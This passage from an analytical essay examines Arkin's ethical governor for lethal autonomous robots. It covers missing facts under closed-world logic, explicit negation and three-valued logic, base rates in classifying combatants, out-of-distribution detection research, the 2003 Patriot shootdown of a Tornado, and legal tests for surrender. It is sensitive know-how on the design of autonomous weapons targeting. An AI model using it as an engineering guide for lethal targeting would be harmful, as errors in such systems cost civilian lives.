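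The table assumes that each constraint states its condition positively, and negative wording can reverse the result. One of the prototype's prohibitions forbids attacks on enemy units outside the mission boundaries. Programmers could encode its condition as "the target is outside the boundaries" or as "it is not the case that the target is inside the boundaries". The two versions agree when the facts are complete. If the robot has no position data for the target, "outside" counts as false in the first version, so the prohibition does not apply. In the second version, "inside" counts as false, so its negation is true and the robot holds its fire. An obligation can go wrong in a similar way. If the robot must engage any convoy that is not flying a white flag, the obligation still applies when the cameras miss the flag. A missing fact is therefore unsafe if it would have counted against firing,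 but not if it would have counted in favor.

Facts can go missing even when the map is good. The link to outside intelligence may be down, smoke may hide part of the scene, or the robot's own thresholds may filter facts out. In the formal model of behaviour that Briggs sets out, each stimulus has a perceptual class and a measure of certainty, and a behaviour does not respond to a stimulus whose certainty is below the threshold. The design for the governor has a separate threshold for each relevant class. A high threshold for "combatant" makes the robot more cautious, because it needs better evidence before it will attack. But if the evidence generator posts "noncombatant" only above a high threshold, it posts nothing to the blackboard when the signs of a civilian are faint. An engineer who raised every threshold to be cautious would therefore make the robot less cautious about civilians.

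Suppose the evidence generator has the reasonable rule "the target is near a landmark if a mapped landmark lies within 500 metres". To justify negation as failure, logicians have to replace "if" with "if and only if". This makes explicit the hidden premise that the target is not near a landmark if no mapped landmark lies within 500 metres. That premise is false in the unmapped cemetery.

### Either troops or civilians

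Sometimes the robot has partial information that doesn't settle which of two things is true. Suppose a covered lorry leaves an enemy barracks and an intelligence report states that it carries either troops or civilian labourers. Let $T$ stand for "the lorry carries troops" and $C$ for "the lorry carries civilians". The robot has $T \vee C$ but can prove neither $T$ nor $C$. Closing the world adds the negation of each, which gives

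$$\{T \vee C,\ \neg T,\ \neg C\}$$

This set is contradictory, for the same reason that Reiter's assumption implied that a traveller was in neither Boston nor Vancouver. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a theorem prover working from this set could prove both that the attack is forbidden and that it is not. The governor's program would block the attack if it first tried to prove that a prohibition was true, but it could let the attack through if it first tried to prove that every prohibition was false.

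The prototype probably avoids the contradiction because its blackboard seems to hold only single assertions, such as "the target is a muster". Reiter's theorem on Horn clauses covers a database of single facts, so applying the closed-world assumption keeps it consistent. But such a blackboard cannot record "troops or civilians", so the evidence generator must either guess which is true or leave the report out. If it leaves the report out, both $T$ and $C$ count as false, and the robot has a consistent description of a lorry that carries neither troops nor civilians.

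The verdict now depends on how the obligation happens to be worded. If a lorry carries exactly one of the two groups, an obligation to engage lorries that carry troops picks out the same lorries as an obligation to engage lorries that do *not* carry civilians, and a programmer might reasonably think the two interchangeable. Under the closed-world assumption, however, the first obligation does not apply, because $T$ counts as false, and the robot holds its fire. The second does apply, because $\neg C$ counts as true, and the robot may attack.

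Adding a rule that nobody is both a soldier and a civilian would not supply a missing classification. Reiter showed that in a closed Horn database, purely negative statements like this one play no part in finding answers. They work as integrity constraints, so this rule would flag a blackboard that classifies the same man as both.

An interpreter that accepted either/or statements would need a weaker form of closure, such as the generalised closed-world assumption. This treats a fact as false only if it is false in every minimal model, where a minimal model is a way of making all the recorded statements true with as few positive facts as possible. The lorry example has two minimal models, one with troops and one with civilians. Neither $T$ nor $C$ is false in both, so the interpreter adds neither negation and the contradiction disappears.

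Answer set programming handles the lorry in a similar way. The tutorial *Answer Set Programming* (2009) explains that a programmer describes a problem as a logic program whose intended models, called answer sets, represent the solutions. The program for the lorry would have one answer set with troops and another with civilians. A cautious governor could require that an attack be permissible in every answer set, and this attack would then be forbidden because of the answer set with civilians.

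Neither method corrects for the cemetery missing from the map. No recorded statement mentions a landmark near the muster, so no minimal model contains one, and the generalised assumption still counts the landmark as absent. Both methods help when the robot has recorded its uncertainty, but the funeral is harder because nothing in the record suggests any uncertainty.

### Requiring evidence of absence

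A more direct repair is to stop counting missing facts as false. In *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991) note that traditional logic programs cannot deal directly with incomplete information, and they add classical negation to negation as failure. Here "not $p$" means that the program fails to prove $p$, and $\neg p$ means that it proves $p$ false. A hospital could use these two negations to handle a blank allergy field.

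The usual illustration is a school bus at a railway crossing. Two rules for the driver look almost the same, reading the arrow as "if":

$$\text{cross} \leftarrow \text{not train}$$

$$\text{cross} \leftarrow \neg\,\text{train}$$

The first rule lets the bus cross if the driver has no proof that a train is coming. In thick fog he has no such proof, so he crosses. The second rule requires him to establish that no train is coming, for instance by looking along a clear track in both directions. In fog he can't do that, so he waits.

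Arkin's governor can use either form. Let $F_1, \dots, F_m$ be the conditions of its prohibitions, as before. Under the closed-world assumption, an attack passes the prohibition step if the governor proves none of them. With explicit negation, it passes only if the governor proves all of $\neg F_1, \dots, \neg F_m$. In the funeral case, the robot has discriminated the target, so it can prove the landmark prohibition's condition false only by proving that no cultural landmark is nearby. It can't prove that from an incomplete map, so it holds its fire.

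The change would require little new software. Gelfond and Lifschitz point out that a simple preprocessor can eliminate classical negation from a program, in effect by replacing $\neg p$ with a new positive statement. Arkin's programmers could add an assertion such as "area confirmed free of cultural landmarks" and make it a condition of every obligation, and the existing interpreter could evaluate it. If the assertion were missing, it would count as false, no obligation would apply, and the default would prohibit lethal force.

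With both negations available, a designer can also write presumptions in either direction:

$$\neg p \leftarrow \text{not } p \qquad\qquad p \leftarrow \text{not } \neg p$$

The rule on the left is the closed-world assumption for the single predicate $p$. The rule on the right presumes that $p$ is true unless there is proof that it is false. The law of war contains a presumption of the second kind. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a person counts as a civilian if there is doubt about his status. A robot therefore reverses the legal presumption if it treats "civilian" as false whenever it can't prove it true.

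Explicit negation works only if there is real evidence of absence. Suppose the evidence generator searches its map, finds no landmark within 500 metres and posts "area confirmed free of cultural landmarks". The interpreter now has the explicit negative fact it needs, and the robot attacks the funeral. The programmers have still made the closed-world assumption, but in the evidence generator, where an inspector reading the constraints wouldn't see it. To avoid this, they have to specify what may support a negative assertion. A search that returned nothing isn't enough, but a recent survey of the whole area might be, as might a sensor pass in which every part of the blast radius was visible.

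### A third truth value

Three-valued logic reaches much the same result by letting a statement be true, false or unknown. In Stephen Kleene's version, the negation of an unknown statement is unknown. "A and B" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and otherwise unknown. "A or B" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise unknown.

At the unmapped cemetery, "TargetDiscriminated" is true and the landmark condition is unknown, so the prohibition is unknown. The governor allows an attack only if every prohibition is false. That requirement now has the value "unknown", and so does the full formula for allowing an attack, if its other parts are true. The robot holds its fire as long as the weapon gate opens only for "true". If an engineer built the gate to open for anything except "false", the missing fact would again allow the attack.

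Under Kleene's rules, the robot has to resolve only the unknowns that could change the verdict. If a prohibition has two conditions and the robot can establish that one is false, the prohibition is false even if the other is unknown. Likewise, one true obligation is enough even if the rest are unknown.

Kleene's rules can also be more cautious than proof in ordinary logic. Suppose the robot has obligations to engage tanks and to engage rocket launchers, and the target is certainly one or the other. In ordinary logic, reasoning by cases proves that one of the obligations applies. Kleene's rules assign "unknown" to each obligation separately, and therefore also to "one or the other applies". The robot then holds its fire on a lawful target that its orders require it to attack. The logic doesn't produce the opposite mistake, because any formula that Kleene's rules make true is also provable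 in ordinary logic from the same facts.

A third value, "unknown", also lets the planning system look for the missing fact. Arkin's design already lets a robot manoeuvre to get a better view when its certainty about a target is too low. An "unknown" on the landmark prohibition could similarly trigger a flight over the site or a question to the commander. If the interpreter has already turned "unknown" into "false", the planning system gets no signal that a fact is missing.

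### Closing only the lists that are complete

Designers who use explicit negation or a third truth value can still keep the closed-world assumption for predicates whose records are complete. A list of kill zones can be complete in the same way as an airline's own timetable, because the commander who draws the zones decides where they are. If a target is not inside any listed zone, it is outside all of them.

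A register of hospitals is a less clear case. It may list every permanent hospital in a district on the day of the survey but miss a clinic that opened in a tent last week. Designers can mark part of a database as complete for a stated area, period and type of building, so that the robot reads a missing entry as "no" only within those limits. A complete list of civilians walking about in the open is unlikely to exist, so the robot should treat whether any are present as unknown until it has evidence.

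Completeness can also be lost when a query combines several lists. Suppose the robot has a complete register of hospitals but incomplete records of which ones have patients. It can conclude that there is no hospital near the target if a search of the register finds none. But a search for nearby hospitals with patients might find none only because a patient record is missing, so the robot cannot conclude from that result that a nearby hospital is empty.

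Somebody has to state whether each register is complete and keep that statement up to date, because the entries alone don't show whether any are missing. If someone wrongly states that a register is complete, the robot again treats any protected site missing from it as absent.

### The cost of proving twenty absences

All these repairs make the robot hold its fire more often, including in cases where an attack would be lawful. Suppose that before each attack the governor must prove twenty absences, such as no hospital in the blast radius, no cultural landmark nearby and no sign of surrender. Suppose also that when the thing really is absent, the robot can prove it 95% of the time, and that the twenty proofs succeed or fail independently. The probability that it can prove all twenty in a lawful case is

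$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

The robot would be able to attack in about 36% of the cases in which an attack would be lawful. To reach 90%, it would have to prove each absence about 99.5% of the time.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposed attacks, 900 are lawful because all twenty things are absent. In the other 100, a protected site or person is present but missing from the record. If the robot treats missing facts as false and nothing else stops it, it carries out all 1,000 attacks, including the 100 wrongful ones. If it must prove the absences, it carries out about 323 of the lawful attacks and none of the wrongful ones, provided that it never wrongly concludes that something is absent.

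The 36% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the twenty proofs fail independently. The robot could attack in 95% of lawful cases if all twenty succeeded or failed together, and in none if the failures never overlapped, because every case would then contain one. Proofs that depend on the same weather and sensors probably tend to fail together. One clear pass over an empty plain might prove most of the twenty absences at once, and a dust storm might prevent nearly all the proofs. The true figure would then be somewhere above 36%.

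Applying the closed-world assumption only to complete lists also reduces the number of lawful attacks the robot must forgo. If the mission order or a reliable register settles twelve of the twenty questions, the robot still has to prove eight absences, and $0.95^8$ is about 0.66, so it could attack in roughly two thirds of lawful cases.

Commanders might still find that too few, particularly if friendly troops were under fire while the robot waited for evidence. They could easily get around this because operators can override the prototype's constraints. If an operator switched off the landmark prohibition, the robot would no longer need proof that there was no landmark, and it could attack a muster in a cemetery even if the cemetery was on the map.

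## Recognising the situation from sensor data

In the example of the twenty absences, the robot that had to prove each absence made no wrongful attacks only because it never wrongly concluded that something was absent. Robots with real sensors make that mistake, and they also detect things that are not there. Neither explicit negation nor a third truth value solves this problem, so Condition 2, that the facts recorded in $r(a)$ are true of $a$, has to be established separately.

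### From a percept to a fact

In Arkin's notation, the perceptual system describes each stimulus with a pair $(p, \lambda)$, where $p$ is the class and $\lambda$ the certainty. If $\tau_p$ is the threshold for that class, the robot treats the stimulus as a $p$ when

$$\lambda \ge \tau_p$$

Suppose the threshold for "combatant" is 0.95 and the camera picks out three men, with certainties of 0.94, 0.96 and 0.999. Only the last two pass, and the rules then treat them the same, because "the target is discriminated" is true of both. The collateral damage estimator counts the people around the target, but nothing in the published search adds the 4% chance that the second man is himself a civilian.

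Arkin's group left open how the robot should update these certainties with outside intelligence, but expected the method to be probabilistic. They acknowledged that it was a major assumption that a robot could discriminate targets accurately "despite the fog of war". Arkin had reasons for optimism, since a robot can carry sensors that outperform a soldier's eyes and can quickly combine reports from many sources. But he warned in 2007 that a lethal response to a misidentified situation is unacceptable. His closed-world rule can't prevent such a response, because it takes the classification as given. If a robot has classified a wedding party as a muster of enemy soldiers, its constraints cover the situation as classified, so the rule doesn't block a lethal response.

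### Ten combatants among a thousand people

In an invented example, a robot watches a town of 1,000 people, ten of whom are combatants. Its classifier flags 95% of the combatants and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else as combatants. On average, it flags 9.5 combatants and 9.9 of the other 990 people. About 51% of the people it flags are therefore not combatants, even though it classifies 99% of the town correctly.

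Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

$$P(\text{combatant} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 0.49$$

The proportion of mistakes among the people flagged depends on how many of the people in front of the camera are combatants. In an enemy barracks where 900 of 1,000 people are combatants, the same classifier would flag 855 combatants and one non-combatant. If the robot strays from the barracks into the town, it keeps the threshold set before the mission, but the proportion of mistakes rises from about 0.1% to about 50%.

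A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms and misses more combatants. Here is how that might look in the town:

| Classifier's rates at the threshold | Combatants flagged, of 10 | Others flagged, of 990 | Share of flagged people who are not combatants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 95% of combatants, 1% of others | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| Flags 80% of combatants, 0.1% of others | 8 | 0.99 | 11% |
| Flags 50% of combatants, 0.01% of others | 5 | 0.099 | 2% |

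In the second row, the robot misses 1.5 more combatants than in the first and wrongly flags about nine fewer people. That looks like a good trade, but someone has to show that the classifier achieves the lower error rate. To be 95% confident that it wrongly flags no more than 0.01% of noncombatants, testers would need to try it on about 30,000 noncombatants without a single error, and those people would have to resemble the people of this town.

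The law of war does not specify a value for $\tau$. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) observe in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that abstract discussions tend to treat the certainty needed for an attack as a particular threshold at which the attacker is "certain enough". Arkin's $\tau$ is a threshold of this kind. But setting it to 0.95 does not determine what share of the robot's targets may turn out to be civilians, because that share also depends on the proportion of civilians among the people present.

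These numbers are worse than they would be for some of the targets in Arkin's simulations. Civilians hardly ever drive tanks, so a robot that targets only tanks has a far smaller proportion of civilians among its possible targets. The problem is worst for individual people and ordinary vehicles, where civilians vastly outnumber fighters.

### Certainty in testing and in the field

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, it should be right in 95% of the cases it scores at 0.95. Engineers measure calibration on test data, and it may not hold on a real mission.

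Suppose engineers test the classifier from the town on 500 combatants and 500 other people. It flags 475 of the combatants and five of the others, so 99% of the people it flags are combatants. The engineers could reasonably attach a certainty of 0.99 to the label. In the town, the right figure for the same classifier is 0.49, because combatants make up a much smaller share of the people there.

If someone knows the mixture in the field, there is a simple correction. The test results give odds of 475 to 5, or 95 to 1, that a flagged person is a combatant. Multiplying by the ratio of the field odds to the test odds gives

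$$95 \times \frac{10/990}{500/500} \approx 0.96$$

which is again slightly worse than even. But the correction requires someone to know that about 1% of the people in the town are combatants, and that is close to what the commander sent the robot to find out.

People and objects can also look different in the field. Suppose it is harvest time and many farmers are carrying long tools over their shoulders. If the classifier wrongly flags 3% of noncombatants instead of 1%, it flags about 30 of them along with the same 9.5 combatants, and three quarters of its flags are wrong. Adjusting for the mixture of combatants and noncombatants would not correct this, because the classifier's error rate has changed. Its scores may not fall either, because a rake that resembles a rifle can get a high score for the same reason that a rifle does.

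### What a camera can tell about a person

The town example assumes that a camera can usually detect whether someone is a combatant. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, disputes this in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012). He accepts that a robot's sensors may identify a human being, but thinks they reveal little about whether that person is a combatant. He also argues that programmers have no usable definition of "civilian" to encode, because the 1977 Protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Even with adequate sensors, he says, the robot would lack the battlefield awareness and common sense that soldiers use to interpret what they see.

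A modern classifier learns from labelled examples and doesn't need a written definition, which weakens the earlier point about definitions. But someone has to label the examples, and a soldier reviewing a video often can't tell whether a man in ordinary clothes is a fighter. If the labels are guesses, the classifier learns to reproduce them, and testing it against more guesses will overstate its accuracy.

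In *Robotic Warfare* (2012), the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the cognitive scientist Paul Bello distinguish places where everyone present is a combatant from places where fighters and civilians mix. In a desert tank battle, a robot may need to recognise only the enemy's equipment. In a town it must work out who is a combatant, which they say often requires attributing intentions to people. Human Rights Watch, citing them in *Losing Humanity* (2012), gives the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier can see what is happening, but a robot might record one person running towards it and two armed people.

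Guarini and Bello also argue that a system without emotions could not use its own states to predict what other people will feel or do. That seems right, but a machine might learn to predict people's behaviour from recordings without feeling anything, so it doesn't follow that the task is impossible. Their point about intention is stronger. A man digging beside a road may be burying a bomb or repairing a pipe, and if both cases produce the same sensor reading, no threshold separates them. The robot would have to watch for longer, or learn something about the man that the camera doesn't show. (What would count in law as taking part in the fighting, or as surrendering, is a further matter.)

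The principle of distinction applies to the weapon as well as to each attack. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) identifies Articles 51 and 57 of the 1977 Protocol as particularly relevant to autonomous weapons. Article 51 prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective and attacks by means that cannot be directed at one. A robot that can tell soldiers from farmers in the desert but not in a market town is arguably such a means when used in the town.

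### Classifiers pick from the classes they have

Arkin's default prohibition is supposed to take over when a robot meets something its constraints don't cover. This only works if the robot describes that thing differently from the cases the constraints do cover. An ordinary classifier makes this difficult because it assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes.

Consider a classifier that knows tanks, lorries and buses. For an image $x$ it computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

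$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities of the three classes always add up to one, so none is left for "something else". Suppose the camera records a tracked drilling rig that is searching for water, a machine that appears nowhere in the training data. Its tracks and long boom produce a score of 4 for "tank" and 0 for each of the other two classes. The probability of "tank" is then $e^4/(e^4+2)$, or about 0.96, which clears a threshold of 0.95. The probability is this high because the rig looks much more like a tank than like a lorry or a bus, which can be true even if it doesn't look much like a tank.

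No constraint covers drilling rigs, so by Arkin's rule the robot should hold its fire. But the blackboard lists the rig as a tank. If the robot also classifies it as the enemy's, which it might do from its location, the obligation to engage enemy tanks is true and the default prohibition does not apply. Whether the constraints cover a situation therefore depends on what the robot recognises as well as on what the programmers wrote.

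Engineers try to fix this by adding a detector for unfamiliar inputs, a method called out-of-distribution detection. The detector gives each input a familiarity score, and the robot rejects inputs whose score is too low. One family of detectors uses the classifier's output and treats an input as unfamiliar if the highest class probability is low. Another family uses the features that the network computes just before it chooses a class, and measures how far the new input's features are from those of each class's training examples.

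Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither class probabilities nor feature distances measure whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. A low class probability shows that the classifier can't separate the known classes, which also happens with familiar images that contain two objects. A large distance shows that the features are unusual, but training doesn't require a classifier to learn features that it doesn't need for its own classes. A network that has learned only to tell cars from trucks may therefore classify a dog as a truck with high confidence.

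They demonstrated this by showing images of dogs to a network trained on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. They measured a distance-based detector with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. The detector scored 0.537, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so it represented the dogs much as it represented cats.

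One way to handle unfamiliar objects is to add a class called "anything else" and train it on examples. Li and colleagues did this with a network that had to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In a military robot, the class would work for civilian machines like the ones the engineers had included, but it might fail on the drilling rig because they hadn't thought of it.

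Detection of unfamiliar images improves only slowly as networks get larger. To estimate the best possible result, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no detector has in the field. Even with the largest network they tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's error on a difficult set of images was more than 5%, and actual detectors did considerably worse.

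### Why familiar data alone cannot settle it

There is also a theoretical limit on what a detector can learn from training images alone. Suppose the images contain tanks, lorries and buses but no drilling rigs. Rigs may be a normal but rare part of the robot's surroundings that the sample missed, or they may be foreign to those surroundings. The training images are identical in both cases, so the detector must treat a rig the same way in both, and it will be wrong in one of them.

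Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved theorems about this kind of problem in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given more and more familiar examples, approaches the lowest error possible with the classifiers available to it. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data in some permitted collection. They proved that if the collection contains every possible combination, detection is not learnable for any set of classifiers that can make the distinction at all. This is because familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, as they would if a militia drove the same pickup trucks as the local farmers.

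Fang and colleagues proved that the difficulty can remain even when nothing unfamiliar ever looks exactly like something familiar. Their proof relies on three fairly mild conditions. Each possible input must be rejected by at least one of the available classifiers. There must be no limit on how many different inputs a classifier can accept as familiar. And the set of classifiers must have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexibly it can sort inputs into two groups.

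They also proved that detection is learnable in some cases, such as for images when the unfamiliar ones differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They concluded that one algorithm should not be expected to work everywhere, so different settings need different algorithms. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the analysis to AUROC and came to the same conclusion, so the limit doesn't depend on counting errors at a single threshold.

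Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found somewhat more positive results. They allowed the number of examples an algorithm needs to vary with the data, instead of requiring one number that suffices in every case. Even then, detection is not guaranteed to be learnable just because familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. But it becomes learnable if the two are always at least some fixed distance apart.

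Their procedure is much like Arkin's default prohibition, applied to perception. It considers every permitted combination of familiar and unfamiliar data that could have produced the training examples, and accepts an input only if it is familiar under all of them. It therefore never accepts an unfamiliar input, though at first it also rejects many familiar ones. This guarantee holds only if the true combination is one the designers permitted. A robot's designers would have to know in advance that civilian objects always differ from military ones by some minimum amount in the sensor data, and an enemy can try to remove that difference, for example by painting a lorry to look like a bus.

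Detectors can still be useful in practice. The theorems concern guarantees over whole collections of cases, and a detector can do well on the cases that actually arise, though how well it does has to be determined empirically.

### How well detectors do on hard images

Researchers usually test a detector by setting its threshold so that it classifies 95% of familiar images as familiar, then measuring the share of unfamiliar images that it also classifies as familiar. This share is the detector's miss rate, also called FPR@95.

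How often a detector misses unfamiliar images depends heavily on how closely they resemble the familiar ones. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, separates "near" test sets, which resemble the familiar images, from "far" ones, which do not. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector built on a model that matches images with words. Such detectors compare an image with the names of the known classes and with a list of other words, and reject the image if the other words fit better. The detector missed 18.17% of photographs of textures and 60.90% of images in NINCO, a set of objects that are outside the known classes but harder to tell apart from them. It missed 0.01% when the familiar images were small photographs and the unfamiliar ones were handwritten digits.

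*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding recent test that bears on the drilling rig. ImageNet-1k is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but some of its 50,000 validation images show things that belong to none of them. For example, one photograph labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a different kind of fish. The researchers started with 2,597 images that an earlier project had failed to assign to any class. Two trained annotators examined each image independently, and a third joined them when they disagreed. The researchers kept 655 images, covering 522 kinds of object, that definitely belonged to none of the 1,000 classes.

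The study then tested 21 detectors on each of eight networks trained or fine-tuned to recognise the classes. The best combination had a miss rate of 64.4%. For the weakest network, the best detector had a miss rate of 80.2%. The study also tested models that match images with text. Every combination of classifier and detector in the study had a miss rate of at least 51%.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Miss rate | Source |
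|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | Handwritten digits | 0.01% | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |
| ImageNet-1k | Textures | 18.17% | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |
| ImageNet-1k | NINCO | 60.90% | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |
| ImageNet-1k | Fi-ImageNet-1k | 64.4% (best of the eight trained networks) | Rozumnyi and colleagues |

The last two rows come from different types of model, so their similarity doesn't show that the two sets are equally hard. For one of the strongest networks that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, the lowest miss rate on NINCO was roughly a quarter of the lowest rate on the new images. Detectors had therefore made real progress on NINCO, but most of it did not carry over to the new, harder set.

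The 64.4% figure is not a fair estimate of how often a military robot would accept unfamiliar objects. It comes from single photographs of everyday things, chosen because they are hard, and people also mislabelled them when building ImageNet. A robot might have video, radar and intelligence reports as well. Still, the cases that matter most for distinction are those in which an unfamiliar object resembles a familiar one.

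Even a fairly good detector would produce many false warnings. Suppose a robot takes 10,000 readings, 100 of them unfamiliar. With a miss rate of 64.4%, the detector rejects about 36 of these and misses the other 64. It also rejects 5% of the 9,900 familiar readings, or 495, so only about 7% of its warnings are about something unfamiliar. An engineer or commander who sees the robot keep stopping needlessly will be tempted to relax the threshold, and the detector will then accept more drilling rigs as familiar.

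Designers also can't rely on published scores alone to choose a detector. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector changes with the domain of the familiar images. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) tested a refinement that pulls an image's features towards the known classes before scoring it. With the same rule and number of steps, the refinement raised AUROC on held-out validation data but lowered it on the target benchmarks. The refinement can only raise an image's familiarity score, which doesn't help if the scores of unfamiliar images rise more than those of familiar ones.

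Test results also depend on how researchers hold out data. Some detectors are trained partly on examples of unfamiliar images, then tested on different images from the same unfamiliar dataset. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) held out the entire dataset instead. Across a series of increasingly elaborate detectors, the reported gains rose under the usual test but not under the stricter one, which suggests that the detectors had learned to recognise the dataset. The common practice of tuning a single constant on a designated validation set did not inflate the results. To learn how a robot will respond to objects nobody thought of, testers should presumably keep whole categories of object away from its developers.

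A more promising approach may be to drop the fixed list at the recognition stage. Rozumnyi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 describe each image in open-ended terms, so it could output names outside the 1,000 classes. A similar model on a robot might output "drilling rig". But the constraints still contain fixed terms such as "enemy tank", and some component has to match the description to them. The annotators also had reverse image searches, the original labels and plenty of time, and still could not settle on a label for 980 of the 2,597 images.

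### A Tornado classified as a missile

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading for the battery. The battery's human operators, who had about a minute to decide, chose to fire.

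In findings published in 2004, a Ministry of Defence board of inquiry reported that the system classified missiles by their flight profile, using broad criteria based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than on the threat from Iraq. The returning Tornado met these criteria. The battery also sent the aircraft an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no answer. The board thought the most likely reason was a fault in the power supply to the Tornado's equipment. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace.

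The Tornado was a familiar kind of object, unlike, perhaps, a drilling rig. But the criteria for a hostile missile were so broad that the aircraft's flight on that approach met all of them, and it was mislabelled. The missing reply should have counted for less than it did, because a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder doesn't answer a query any more than a hostile missile does. To treat silence as evidence of an enemy, the crew needed to know how often friendly transponders fail, which is the base-rate problem again.

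### Holding fire when unsure

Arkin's reply to much of this is that soldiers often shoot at people they haven't identified because waiting could get them killed, whereas a robot has no need to defend itself. When it is unsure, it can hold its fire, move closer or ask for more information, even if it is destroyed as a result. It can therefore apply a much stricter threshold for firing than a frightened young soldier at a checkpoint could.

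The Tornado case partly supports him. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, and the board thought that if they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. An unmanned battery whose commanders were willing to lose it could have waited. But many armed systems protect other people. If the missile had been real and aimed at a barracks, holding fire would have put the soldiers inside at risk. A robot guarding a convoy could likewise endanger the people in it by waiting.

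Arkin's reply also assumes that the robot detects when it is uncertain. In the town, the threshold already screens out everyone about whom the classifier is not certain enough. The 9.9 noncombatants it flags have passed that threshold, so nothing prompts the robot to check them. The same is true of the drilling rig, with its certainty of 0.96, and of an unfamiliar object that the detector has accepted as familiar. More caution about doubtful cases does not help here unless the stricter threshold is high enough to make these cases count as doubtful.

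Designers could require a second look before every attack, however high the robot's confidence after the first. How much this helps depends on how often the two looks make the same mistakes. If the second look has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it confirms about nine of the ten combatants, and an average of 0.1 of the 990 other people is flagged both times, so about 1% of the confirmed targets are noncombatants. But a rake that looks like a rifle in one video frame will probably look like one in the next. If half of the people wrongly flagged the first time are wrongly flagged again, about five noncombatants remain alongside the nine combatants, or 35% of the total. A different kind of sensor would share fewer of the camera's mistakes. It might show that the rake has no metal barrel, but it would not help with a farmer who carries a real rifle to guard his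 sheep.

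## Deciding what a legal term covers

Suppose a robot knows every physical fact about the farmer with the rifle. He carries it to guard his sheep, and on some evenings he telephones a local militia when army lorries drive past his field. Under the law of war, the army may attack a civilian only while he takes a "direct part in hostilities". Whether his calls amount to that depends on what the phrase covers, which a better camera wouldn't show.

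Condition 3 requires the machine, or the people who prepare its data, to apply such terms correctly. Arkin's group had to do this for the simulated funeral, where someone decided before take-off that a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. Applying the terms that protect people takes much more judgment.

### Surrender

The 1977 Additional Protocol I protects an enemy who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The Protocol doesn't specify what counts as a clear expression, and Arkin acknowledges in his 2007 report that no clear rule sets the form a surrender must take. White flags and raised hands are common, but a tank crew may instead turn its turret to the rear, and a man with broken arms may only be able to lie still. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, waved white cloths at a small unmanned aircraft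 that was spotting targets for an American battleship. The sailors watching its video took this as a surrender.

People who agree on what someone is doing can still disagree about whether it is a surrender. In February 2007 an American Apache helicopter in Iraq was pursuing two men after a mortar attack. According to US military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010, the crew reported that the men wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that they could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets, and the crew killed them. The crew had recognised the gesture correctly, but its legal effect was in dispute because nobody was on the ground to take the men prisoner.

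Arkin's governor suppresses an attack on someone who has surrendered, so some component has to determine when to assert that a person has surrendered. Its programmers could use a broad test that counts any raised arm, white cloth, dropped weapon or motionless body as a surrender. "Surrender" appears in a prohibition, so if the test is too broad, the robot spares people it could lawfully attack. For a term in an obligation, such as "enemy tank", a narrow test is the cautious choice.

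Let $K$ be the set of cases a legal term covers and $k$ the set of cases in which the program's test for that term returns true. A test used in an obligation is safe if $k \subseteq K$, and a test used in a prohibition is safe if $K \subseteq k$. To confirm either condition, someone has to know a good deal about $K$, which for surrender includes signals no soldier has thought of yet. Broad tests are also easy to exploit. If enemies learn that the robot spares anyone lying still, they can lie still until it has passed.

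### Taking a direct part in hostilities

The treaties don't define direct participation. In 2009, after six years of consulting experts, the International Committee of the Red Cross published its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. Under the guidance, a civilian's act must meet three criteria:

1. It is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
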